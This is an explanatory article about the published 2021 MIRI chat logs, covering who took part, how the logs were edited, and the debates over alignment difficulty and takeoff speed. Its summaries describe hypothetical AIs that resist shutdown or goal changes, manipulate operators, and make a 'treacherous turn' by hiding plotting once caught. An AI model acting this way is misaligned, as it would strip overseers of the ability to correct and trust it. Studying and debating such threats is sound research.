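# The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations as Published Records of Alignment Reasoning

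## What the conversations were and how they were published

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are twelve chat logs in which researchers argue about artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. They disagree about how hard this will be for very capable systems and how suddenly such systems will arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, hosted the conversations in autumn 2021 and posted the logs over the following winter. On its index page for the series, MIRI described the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The series is now called the *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

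People usually publish arguments of this kind as finished essays. In the logs, readers can see experts misread each other, reword their points, and then either make themselves understood or give up. The logs are therefore a good test of how well a raw record of an argument conveys the reasoning behind it.

### The speakers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something surprising happens, appears in every log. His colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger also took part. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated and sometimes argued, and Bensinger later edited the logs.

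The series page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists employers for most of the participants from outside MIRI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Paul Christiano came from the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah from Google's laboratory DeepMind, and Carl Shulman from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Richard Ngo was at OpenAI by the time the logs came out. Three others spoke less: Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk; and Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who later founded the AI-testing group METR. MIRI's opponents therefore included staff of two laboratories building the technology under discussion. *AI views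 and disagreements AMA*, the notice for the public question session at the end, lists them all as taking part in a personal capacity.

MIRI had mostly withdrawn into its own research between 2018 and 2020. According to MIRI's index, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to Yudkowsky by September 2021 because he thought the field had made almost no progress. MIRI set up a Discord server to work through its disagreements with Ngo, Open Philanthropy staff and others. In the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky opened the first session by saying that he thought alignment was extremely difficult, that some people seemed not to, and that he hoped they could settle the matter that day. He and Christiano were still debating twelve weeks later.

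### How the talks ran and what the editors changed

The first session began at eleven in the morning on 5 September, with spectators reading along. Yudkowsky and Ngo typed for ninety minutes. At minute 85, Soares noted the time and suggested using the remainder to tidy up a summary Ngo had just made of Yudkowsky's position. He then called a 45-minute break and invited the spectators to comment. Yudkowsky and Ngo returned early. Soares restarted the discussion by naming the question he thought was central to the dispute, and Ngo answered it even though Soares had asked them not to get sidetracked doing so.

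The record is mostly chat. Ngo and Soares also kept running summaries in Google Docs, where other people left comments in the margin, and MIRI published both the summaries and the comments. One log between Yudkowsky and Christiano opens with Yudkowsky typing his reactions as he reads Christiano's 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds", and the two talk to each other only afterwards. Another log is a position paper by Ngo, who felt that he had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views and should present some of his own. MIRI published it with the comments in place. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), also includes emails and later follow-ups. A colour key at the top of each log identifies the different kinds of text.

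*2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Bensinger as the editor and credits Matthew Graves with helping on the formatting. According to MIRI's preface to the first log, the editors corrected typos, reworded a handful of sentences, and added paragraph breaks, links and figures. They removed the names of people who did not want to appear and, by their account, nothing else of substance. They also moved some messages, marking the places with extra timestamps. For example, a question that Ngo typed at 11:32 comes after a passage that Yudkowsky finished at 11:33. Two people in a live chat often type at once, so the orderly turn-taking on the page is partly the editors' work. The reordering hardly changes what anyone claimed, but it matters more for judging whether a speaker dodged a question or had not seen it yet.

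MIRI called the transcripts a complete record of several Discord channels, but they don't include everything the speakers thought or had told each other. Yudkowsky was evidently writing with publication in mind, since he declined in the first session to speculate "in print" about what current methods lacked. He also withheld the drastic plan he favoured and discussed a stand-in. He mentioned that he had been working separately with Cotra on explaining his deepest intuitions about intelligence, and was therefore reluctant to cover them again in chat. Ngo, who had been about to ask for that explanation, replied that making it public seemed less pressing if Cotra's work would do so anyway, though he still thought a brief attempt worthwhile. A reader who finds a gap in the argument at that point cannot tell from the transcript whether the reasoning has the same gap.

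Some of the text was also written later than its place in the log suggests. The September log opens with a comment that Yudkowsky wrote on 6 November, after rereading it. He explained that he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions, and that this mismatch made his own replies look evasive.

### Dates, length and contents

MIRI posted the first log on 15 November 2021, the date listed in the archive of GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. Eight had been published by the time of MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), and the last appeared on 28 February 2022. Each appeared on MIRI's blog and on three forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum.

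The conversations continued after the first logs were published. Christiano and Yudkowsky's final exchange continued until 27 November, nearly two weeks after the public had begun reading and commenting, and the final log opens with extracts from the public discussion of an earlier log. The September logs are closer to a conversation among colleagues than the later ones.

The logs fall into three parts, with the dates and subjects that MIRI gives in its index.

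| Part | Main speakers | Dates of the talks (2021) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ngo and Yudkowsky; then Christiano, Soares and Tallinn | 5–20 September | How hard alignment is; whether an AI strong enough to protect the world must be dangerous; a first round on the speed of AI progress |
| Two | Christiano and Yudkowsky, with Cotra and Shulman; then a group of nine | 20 September – 2 October | Whether AI will advance smoothly or in jumps; how to forecast technology |
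| Three | Ngo, Christiano and Shah, each with Yudkowsky; comments from others | 25 September – 27 November | Ngo's case for more optimism; near-term predictions; why a system's abilities might outrun its alignment |

Part Two also includes two essays. The first is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks a method that uses comparisons with biology to forecast when AI will arrive. The second is Karnofsky's reply.

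MIRI opened a LessWrong thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), for discussing the whole series, and Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah were due to answer questions there on 2 March 2022. One reader cited the site's count of 198,846 words and asked whether anyone planned to invest in summaries. At 250 words a minute, the series takes about thirteen hours to read. In September 2025, Barnett (2025) released a version in AI-generated speech in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, a personal project he took on because he thought no good audio existed.

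### The vocabulary

The speakers assume a lot of background knowledge. MIRI lists whole books as background reading, including Yudkowsky's *Rationality: A–Z* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a newcomer who has read neither will find little explanation of the following terms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, such as running a laboratory, writing its software and negotiating its lease. The speakers' usual example of AI at the time is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The first log appeared a year before ChatGPT. Alignment means that an AGI pursues what its makers intend. A cleaning robot has an alignment problem if it hides dirt from its own camera, but not if it simply cannot hold a mop. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible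 cleaning robot stops when someone reaches for its off switch, even if the floor is half done.

"Pivotal act" is Yudkowsky's term for an action that stops any later AGI from destroying the world. He expected that, even if all went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it for all of them to be careful, so someone would have to perform a pivotal act before then. His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip AI runs on. He uses it to show how powerful the act must be, and says it is not what he would actually do.

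In the logs, "consequentialism" means searching over possible futures and choosing actions that lead to high-scoring ones, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. A chess program does this on a small scale if it looks through sequences of moves and plays the most promising, but not if it only recites memorised openings. Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument over how hard alignment is depends heavily on how much an AI can do by drawing on what it has memorised instead of searching.

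Takeoff is the transition from AI that has a small impact to AI that changes the world. A hard takeoff is a sudden jump, while a soft takeoff is steep but continuous, with obvious economic effects well before any system could seize control. Yudkowsky said in the first session that it would not surprise him if the world ended before self-driving cars reached the mass market, which would be an extremely hard takeoff. Christiano thought that GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology and that scaling it up over decades would gradually increase its impact.

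The remaining terms are about arguing. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the larger question. Ngo proposed a pivotal act in which AI does alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky objected that an AI able to do this would already be among the most dangerous to operate. Ngo replied that this seemed to be a crux for him, since he would have to give up much of his optimism if Yudkowsky was right. The object level is the question itself, such as whether a safe AI could do useful alignment research. The meta level is how people should reason about that question, such as whether to trust a theory that has made no successful predictions in advance.

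A speaker's mainline is the course of events the speaker considers most likely, described concretely. Someone whose mainline includes government intervention should be able to say which government would step in, after what event, and with what law. Yudkowsky used the word in the logs, but in the March thread, six months after the first session, careful listeners were still unsure what he meant by it. Christiano said he might not understand the word. Shah thought it required a confident story in which each part was more likely than not, and he could not see why anyone would aim for that. One commenter thought the story only had to be more likely than any alternative, and another treated it as a worked example for checking that one's expectations are consistent. An opponent would have to meet a different standard under each definition.

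### The 2008 debate with Hanson

The logs build on an argument from 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated AI at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where both then wrote. Yudkowsky held that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected slower progress spread across many systems, each built from a great deal of specialised knowledge.

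Within the first half hour of the 2021 talks, Yudkowsky brought up his earlier debate with Hanson and argued that Hanson had since been proved wrong. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each domain, but GPT-3 had a simple design and generalised even more widely than Yudkowsky himself had predicted. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's side of that debate, but also counted it as evidence against Yudkowsky's 2021 view, since the model could do some reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

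They returned to the subject nine days later. According to the reading notes in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's wiki page, Yudkowsky thought his 2008 argument was correct but turned out to be about a different subject. Ngo thought its abstractions had always fitted the world less neatly than Yudkowsky supposed. So thirteen years after a long, public, written debate, its readers and one of its authors disagreed about what it had shown. MIRI was now trying something similar with more speakers and less polish.

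### The evidence about how well they work

The logs offer more than an essay would because they record what each person typed and whether the other could restate it to their satisfaction. They also contain forecasts. MIRI's newsletter reported that after the talks, Christiano drew up terms for a bet with Yudkowsky on when AI would master the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Later events can settle such a bet, but a correct forecast is evidence that its author understood AI, not that a reader understood the author.

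Shah's emails are more useful for that. He drafted a summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for his newsletter and sent it to both of them, and they marked what he had got wrong. This was close to a comprehension test graded by the debaters, but Shah was the only reader tested, and he was an expert in the field.

Ordinary readers wrote comments, wiki notes and summaries. *MIRI Conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, for example, is a reader's digest of one log, written for a competition in Berkeley. These readers chose to read the logs and mostly finished them, so their reports provide little information about people who stopped early. The participants gave their own verdicts in the March thread and afterwards. They could tell whether an opponent had understood them, but were no better placed than anyone else to judge how a stranger would interpret the conversations.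 People have since tried the format with other speakers and different rules.

None of this is a controlled study of whether readers of the transcripts can reproduce the reasoning better than readers of an essay making the same case. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements more about the history and future of technological change than about the machines. If that is right, two people could follow every technical step in the logs without either changing their mind.

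## The argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky over how hard alignment is

Within two minutes of the start of their first session, Ngo granted that people would find it very difficult to align an arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work by the time the problem became that hard. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to do that work would already be too dangerous to rely on. They argued about this in four live sessions, on 5, 8 and 14 September and 4 October, and in the margins of a paper that Ngo wrote on 25 September.

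### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made his case piecemeal, in answers to questions, so the steps below come from different hours and sometimes different days. He also asked readers not to call any one point his main idea, because he tended to dwell on whatever the other person doubted.

1. The few groups that have AGI at first can choose not to run it at dangerous strength, but this window will be short. Yudkowsky expected that strength to depend on something like a dial: run the same program for longer on more chips and it becomes more capable. He thought AI would spend less than five years near the human level before someone could turn the dial far enough to destroy the world.
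2. Before the window closes, one of those groups has to perform a pivotal act. People cannot do this unaided, or they could do it now. An AI barely cleverer than a person would not be enough either, since in that case it would do to gather the cleverest people alive.
3. Only a powerful search can find a plan for such an act. The plan has to work in a complicated world, and finding it means solving many different subproblems. Training is likelier to hit on one general way of solving them all than on a separate trick for each, and the general way will also work on problems that nobody trained the AI to solve.
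4. A search that good treats interference as one more obstacle. Whatever the AI is trying to achieve, it will achieve less if people switch it off or give it a different goal, so its best plans include ways of preventing that.

If all four steps hold, the makers of the first AI able to save the world will by default be unable to correct it, and they will have months to find a way around this.

Ngo first summarized Yudkowsky as predicting that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying, and insisted on the words "by default". They settled on a version that applied only to the current trajectory. Yudkowsky thought almost any kind of mind was possible in principle. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, you could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, but he didn't expect anyone to have the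 textbook in time.

Some steps are much better supported than others. Yudkowsky did not explain how he arrived at the length of the window. Ngo did not press him on it, and agreed to work with the idea of a pivotal act for the time being, although he thought it assumed doom from the start.

Yudkowsky supported the claim about general search with an analogy and one real case. In the analogy, a system trained only to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. The real case was human evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same abilities later produced nuclear power stations. This shows that general ability can arise from narrow pressures, but it is only one example, and Ngo had reasons to think it was a special case.

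Yudkowsky's more technical argument was about what he called coherence. Suppose a trader trades five apples for something on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples. The trader ends up with one apple fewer and nothing to show for it. An agent that never loses in this way behaves as if it gave every outcome a score (its "utility"), multiplied each score by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. This is expected utility theory, and various theorems lead to it from different assumptions. Yudkowsky inferred that if training stops an AI from wasting resources in this way, it also pushes the AI to act as if it had one consistent goal. The theorems don't specify what that goal is, which was much of his worry.

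As evidence that such an agent resists correction, Yudkowsky described a workshop whose participants spent several days trying to design systems that would let their operators shut them down, and said that every design failed. He did not describe the designs or their flaws in the log, so readers cannot check the result for themselves.

### Soares's laser analogy

On 12 September, four days after the second session, Soares wrote that he was not convinced Ngo had understood Yudkowsky's point about search, and he tried to explain it himself. He described a plan for founding a company that would make the founder rich and admired almost every time anyone tried it, whatever the competition did. He argued that the plan would have to contain ways of noticing trouble and getting back on course, including methods for analysing rivals' psychology and putting pressure on their weak points. Such a plan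 would therefore be alarming, in his view, whether a person, an AI or a time machine wrote it.

In a plan that works, the steps all push in one direction, much as the photons in a laser travel in phase, which lets the beam hit a small and distant target. The plan also has to adapt to obstacles, as if refocusing the beam in fog or redirecting it at a mirror. Most plans are nothing like this. Soares expected that if you forced a detailed plan for saving the world out of a language model, some of its steps would be impossible and others would undo each other.

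Shutting an AI down interferes with its plan by stopping it, and changing the AI's goal interferes by redirecting the plan toward a different outcome. The AI's makers therefore want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except theirs. Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object".

Yudkowsky replied in capitals that it was a good analogy, then added that he had already known why the conclusion was true. Soares had also asked Ngo to paraphrase the argument, to check that he had understood it, but the log contains no paraphrase. The analogy explains the trouble with corrigibility better than anything Yudkowsky wrote in the first two sessions. It makes clear why obedience would have to be a special exception inside a good plan. It doesn't show that training will produce planners this good, and Soares said he was only trying to convey the general form of the argument.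 He guessed that Ngo would accept it and then ask why the world could not be saved without lasers.

### Plans for people to read

On 8 September 2021, Ngo suggested an AI that writes plans for people but doesn't carry them out. He noted that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, does impressive work without pursuing goals, and asked why a planning system should be different.

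Yudkowsky invited Ngo to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that people would have to train the system by giving feedback on its plans, so it might learn to write plans that got good feedback rather than plans that were good. Yudkowsky accepted this, then gave what he considered a deeper answer. He said that even if the system did exactly what its makers asked, it would still be choosing plans by their consequences, and he compared a planner that ignored consequences to "nonwet water".

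Ngo made the proposal more precise by describing an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. It works out how someone could reach a goal in an imagined world but has no goal of its own in the real one. Yudkowsky conceded that this was coherent and might well be less dangerous. But he objected that training might not produce an AI that cared only about hypotheticals, just as natural selection did not produce people who care only about leaving descendants. A plan that would kill its readers in the imagined world might also kill them in the real one. Anyone could also describe the real world to the planner as its hypothetical, and it would then be planning for real situations.

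Ngo hoped that training could yield an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. When Ngo suggested letting the AI output only a short, high-level plan, Yudkowsky typed a one-line program that tells Ngo to save the world. In Yudkowsky's view, the program is safe but useless because the hard and dangerous part is finding a plan worth following.

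By the end of this exchange, Yudkowsky no longer disputed that writing plans differs from acting on them. Neither tried to estimate how much the difference would improve safety.

### AI that does alignment research

Ngo's favourite pivotal act was faster alignment research, but he started with an easier case, proving theorems. He thought an AI could become far better than people at this without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if aliens offered a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem, building a theorem prover would immediately become the obvious line of research.

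Yudkowsky thought science was harder than proving theorems, and he again asked Ngo to predict why. Ngo suggested that people would have to understand and judge the results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments. Planning an experiment already means searching for actions with particular consequences. He also thought that solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines.

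Ngo replied that such abilities come in degrees. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well over that time but forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky counted limits like this among the obvious precautions but doubted that they would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, was trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and turned out to cope with about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised even if it had been a hundredfold.

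Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with an AI they had weakened in this way. He said he could build a very safe rock, but a rock could not save the world. Ngo offered two other pivotal acts. The first was to monitor AGI projects so closely that the US and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The second was to produce arguments or demonstrations strong enough to frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought governments would not do the first. He thought the second required superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align. Ngo said he should think about which pivotal acts he was willing to defend. A month later, at the end of their last session, he still saw concrete governance plans as his next step and expected them to take a long time.

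A reader's comment on the first log by Ngo and Yudkowsky defends the idea more sharply than Ngo did. Yudkowsky agreed that people can usefully work on alignment and that they cannot perform a pivotal act directly. The commenter concluded that some level of ability must be enough for superhuman alignment research but too low for a pivotal act, and admitted that this range might be so narrow that AI would cross it very quickly.

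### Understanding without agency

Both of Ngo's proposals depended on his belief that AIs could come to understand the world better than people do while being much less agentic. By agency he roughly meant having large-scale motives and the ability to pursue them for a long time. He thought that humans were agentic because of how they had evolved. Their ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving maths problems, and the genome passes on so little knowledge that each child has to learn about the world afresh. Nobody trains neural networks that way, and evolution has done very little to optimise human brains for science. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one as good as Einstein at seizing power.

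Yudkowsky accepted most of these facts but rejected the conclusion. He thought GPT-3 lacked goals, and would not grow into an AGI, because it had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on something like maths, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who applied his ability to more than mathematics and science. Von Neumann also had political opinions and even helped to develop the theory of utility.

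Each then accused the other of a bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what proving theorems has in common with manipulating humans will think the two are more separate than they are. Ngo said that people who don't know how different abilities work will lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much quicker to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear. If both biases exist, pointing out that people don't know how these abilities work doesn't support either side.

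To advance the argument, Yudkowsky would have had to describe the machinery he thought these abilities shared. He said he didn't know how to teach it and that people might need homework exercises he had not yet devised. He later added that a correct list of what systems like GPT-3 lacked would help people build AGI. That may be a good reason to withhold the description, but without it his central claim lacks its main support.

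### The demand for advance predictions

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, they first discussed Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky trusted big abstractions too much. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had put great weight on AI improving itself, but AI then made rapid progress without improving itself. Ngo thought another surprise might make "consequentialism" less relevant in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that he had already allowed for surprises by telling people to prepare for a miracle. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability, and neither had noticed until then that they were using the word differently. When asked for a number, Yudkowsky would say only that the chance of a miracle saving the world was below 10%.

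After a break, Ngo asked a clarifying question that took fifty minutes to discuss. He wanted to know whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory, the mathematical version of what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because "protein blobs" trained to run around the savannah had also gone to the Moon.

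Ngo said he was asking for predictions that expected utility theory had got right. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had usually noticed the same things already by common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone knew that beforehand, he said, but evolutionary psychology explains it and its rivals don't. Ngo pointed out that evolutionary theory had gone on to make many novel predictions, and said expected utility theory should do the same if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed.

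Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it can solve many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and use those weights to allocate its resources. Ngo repeated that he wanted successful predictions. Yudkowsky then predicted that people would want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stopped someone from making money, they would look for a way around it. Ngo said that people have often become strongly attached to theories that fit the data they already had, and that making falsifiable predictions was almost the only reliable protection against this.

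Yudkowsky objected that there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that everyone had already seen what they did. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions about those two examples even more striking.

Yudkowsky next asked whether Ngo would call numbers, addition and probability deep theories. Ngo said yes, and that all three had led to novel predictions. Yudkowsky asked for one from probability, and Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve, more or less regardless of how each one behaves. For example, you can predict that the total of a hundred dice will fall between 316 and 384 about 95% of the time. Yudkowsky replied that he should then be able to count every optimisation algorithm that uses expected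 utility as a success for his theory, although he thought such a claim would be too easy and invalid. Ngo thought such successes were better than nothing but reflected shallower properties of the theory.

By then they were arguing about how to behave without good evidence. Yudkowsky said that if he were lost in a forest, he would try to work out which way was north, not announce that he had no tested theory of forests. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that implied they were lost mattered. Soares felt they were going in circles and suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said that would be harder than usual for him because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and they moved on without doing it.

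Yudkowsky was right that a theory can earn credit for explaining what people already know. An observation supports a theory to the extent that the theory makes it more likely than rival theories do, regardless of when it was made. But nearly every theory of human behaviour makes it almost certain that people will want some things more than others, so observing this should not change anyone's mind. Ngo had never doubted such observations, but he did doubt that an AI trained to do research would acquire a general search for outcomes. The only prediction Yudkowsky offered on that subject was the claim they were arguing about.

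Ngo's standard was also unclear. When Yudkowsky asked what prediction would satisfy him, Ngo said only that deep theories tend to shed light in unexpected places. An hour later, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had thought to apply the same test to Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. The question was fair, since Ngo had called some of Christiano's arguments about takeoff pretty strong that morning. Ngo did not answer it. He ended the session by saying that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not yet changed his mind much.

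### Ngo's written case

Eleven days later, Ngo set out his own view in a Google Doc. He wrote that AI had mastered chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein structure prediction, each with far less general ability than people had expected it to need. He thought this would continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

Yudkowsky first objected that Ngo had overstated their disagreement. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before the world ended, but he considered designing nanomachines a different order of problem.

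Ngo then tried to find another explanation for Yudkowsky's best evidence, the leap from chimpanzees to humans. He doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because the two species' brains are similar and had little time to diverge. He attributed the leap instead to bigger brains, small changes in motivation and attention that help children learn from others, and growing up in a rich culture. In his view, chimpanzees may be fairly intelligent but aim their intelligence at the wrong things. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he expected no similar leap from them. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared, which made his account partly hindsight.

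Others found gaps in this. Shulman argued that small improvements could have very large effects in long chains of reasoning. Cutting the chance of error at each of a hundred steps from 1% to 0.1% raises the whole chain's chance of success from about 37% to about 90%. An AI could therefore make its own leap without a new source of culture. Barnes doubted Ngo's comparison between a chimpanzee learning science and a question-answering AI learning to influence the world. Predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science.

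The most practical part of the paper concerned reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. Ngo distinguished between rewarding an AI for bounded tasks, probably with people judging the results, and rewarding it for long-term goals in a rich environment. Most of the catastrophes he imagined came from the second kind of training. He expected that kind to come late, because feedback on long-term goals is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build, and he expected AIs trained on bounded tasks to have changed the world by then.

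Yudkowsky agreed with one reading of this but thought the safety came from the tasks being bounded, and almost none of it from the human feedback. He did not expect a shortage of environments to delay anyone, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He also asked what limited set of questions would be enough to save the world without producing dangerously general machinery in the AI that answered them, and Ngo did not name one.

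Ngo next ranked past government efforts by how much "competent power" they had taken, from the bans on chemical and biological weapons, through the response to Covid and the 156-billion-dollar Apollo programme, up to the two world wars. He then guessed where measures on AI would fall, calling his guesses wild speculation. He thought it would take the US and China about as much effort to stop any other country from leading in AI as the weapons bans had taken. He compared a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy to the fight against climate change, and a joint American and Chinese AGI project to Apollo.

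Yudkowsky called the first comparison "wholly false". He argued that hardly anyone had wanted chemical weapons or made money from them, whereas many countries profit from AI chips. Stopping those countries would take threats of force against former allies and an effort closer to the First World War. He also found it odd that Ngo rated a project the two powers could launch by themselves as harder than one that required them to coerce everyone else.

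Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a ban on chemical weapons, and added that the Soviet Union had built an enormous biological weapons programme after agreeing to ban such weapons. But he told Yudkowsky that the most advanced chips came from a single supply chain, which ran through one Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that this had shifted him somewhat, which is one of the clearest changes of mind in these logs. He and Shulman then agreed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the world could replace them in ten years but not in two.

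Ngo changed his mind too. He wrote that the measures he had listed needed too much competent power to justify his initial optimism about governance. He found the arguments about consequentialism, which Yudkowsky had spent most of September explaining, less convincing than he had expected. Overall, he now put the risk from AI higher than before, because Yudkowsky had made him more pessimistic about politics.

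### Whether shallow thinking can do science

In their last session, on 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find something they could test. Ngo argued that narrow AI would be better at science than a village idiot before anyone built AGI. He reasoned that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee, so it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI stopped improving within that small gap. Yudkowsky said he expected it to stop improving before it reached the village idiot's level. Ngo was pleased and called this a strong prediction.

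Ngo and Yudkowsky could not turn their disagreement into an experiment. Ngo proposed giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and then testing them against GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He thought a fairer test would have people read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and learn to write similar ones. In any case, he regarded rearranging other people's sentences as irrelevant to science. Ngo asked whether narrow AI might produce papers that got good reviews. Yudkowsky thought that would not prove much either, since he recalled that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had got computer-generated nonsense past scientific journals.

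They made more progress when Ngo asked what inventing nanotechnology would involve. Yudkowsky listed steps he thought safe to name: throwing away generalisations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. An AI would have to do this in a field where real tests are expensive and nobody can simulate a billion examples for it to learn from. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, could not invent the concepts this would require. Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contained humans.

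Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made a sudden jump seem more plausible to him, but also made AGI seem further away, leaving more time for narrow AI to be useful. A concrete example had done more to persuade him in a few minutes than hours of talk about consequentialism, though he wondered whether he was partly responding to a general sense that intelligence is magic.

### Soares's crux

Midway through the session on 14 September, Soares named what he saw as a central crux, which was whether "non-scary" thinking, by AI too weak to be dangerous, could end the period of acute risk from dangerous AI. After the last session he described two questions. One was how easily politics or weak AI alone could end the danger. The other was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and whether acquiring it would quickly take AI from harmless to dangerous.

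Tallinn had been working on that second question too. MIRI published his commentary on the first sessions, which he wrote partly to show how a reader was understanding the debate. He pictured a "pit of generality", where an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to improve catastrophically. Yudkowsky largely accepted the picture but divided it into a slide, an edge and a fall. He could not predict how fast an AI would improve on the slide, and he placed the edge not far above the human level and possibly below it. If the slide is long and slow, Ngo's helpful systems have time to work.

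Tallinn also asked about the treacherous turn, the point at which an AI that has seemed cooperative acts against its makers. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might plot openly at first and then learn to hide it, and that its operators would believe they had fixed the problem. This bears on Ngo's expectation that examples of misbehaving AI would persuade governments to act.

Even an AI that did useful alignment research might not settle Soares's first question. Yudkowsky said on 4 October that an AI that learned to solve hard scientific problems would probably have passed the point where shallow thinking kept it safe. Ngo would count the same success as evidence for his side. To tell who was right, someone would need to measure how deeply an AI thinks without relying on how well it does at science, and neither of them proposed a way to do this.

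## The argument over how suddenly AI will advance, and how its forecasts fared

Ngo's hopes depended on people having useful AI for some years before anyone had dangerous AI, which is what Christiano expected. On the night of 14 September 2021, Christiano joined Yudkowsky, who had just written out his objections to the article "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano said that, to the extent Yudkowsky's views implied any predictions about 2015 to 2020, those predictions looked much more wrong than right, and that he would happily bet on predictions for 2025. They argued past midnight and kept returning to the subject until late November.

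### Christiano's slow takeoff

In the article, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy was growing at 3 or 4% a year when they spoke, which doubles it in about twenty years, so even a "slow" takeoff means growth about five times faster than usual. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff would bring big changes sooner, since AI would be transforming the economy before the decisive system arrived. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period near 30%.

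His main reason was financial. He argued that if someone could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and earned six months of enormous profits. Since people want such profits, someone would already have done so.

In the chats he reduced this to two rules of thumb. Giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make steady progress, and many people work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money. AI that is close to transforming the world will be worth a great deal, so the field will be crowded and progress fairly smooth.

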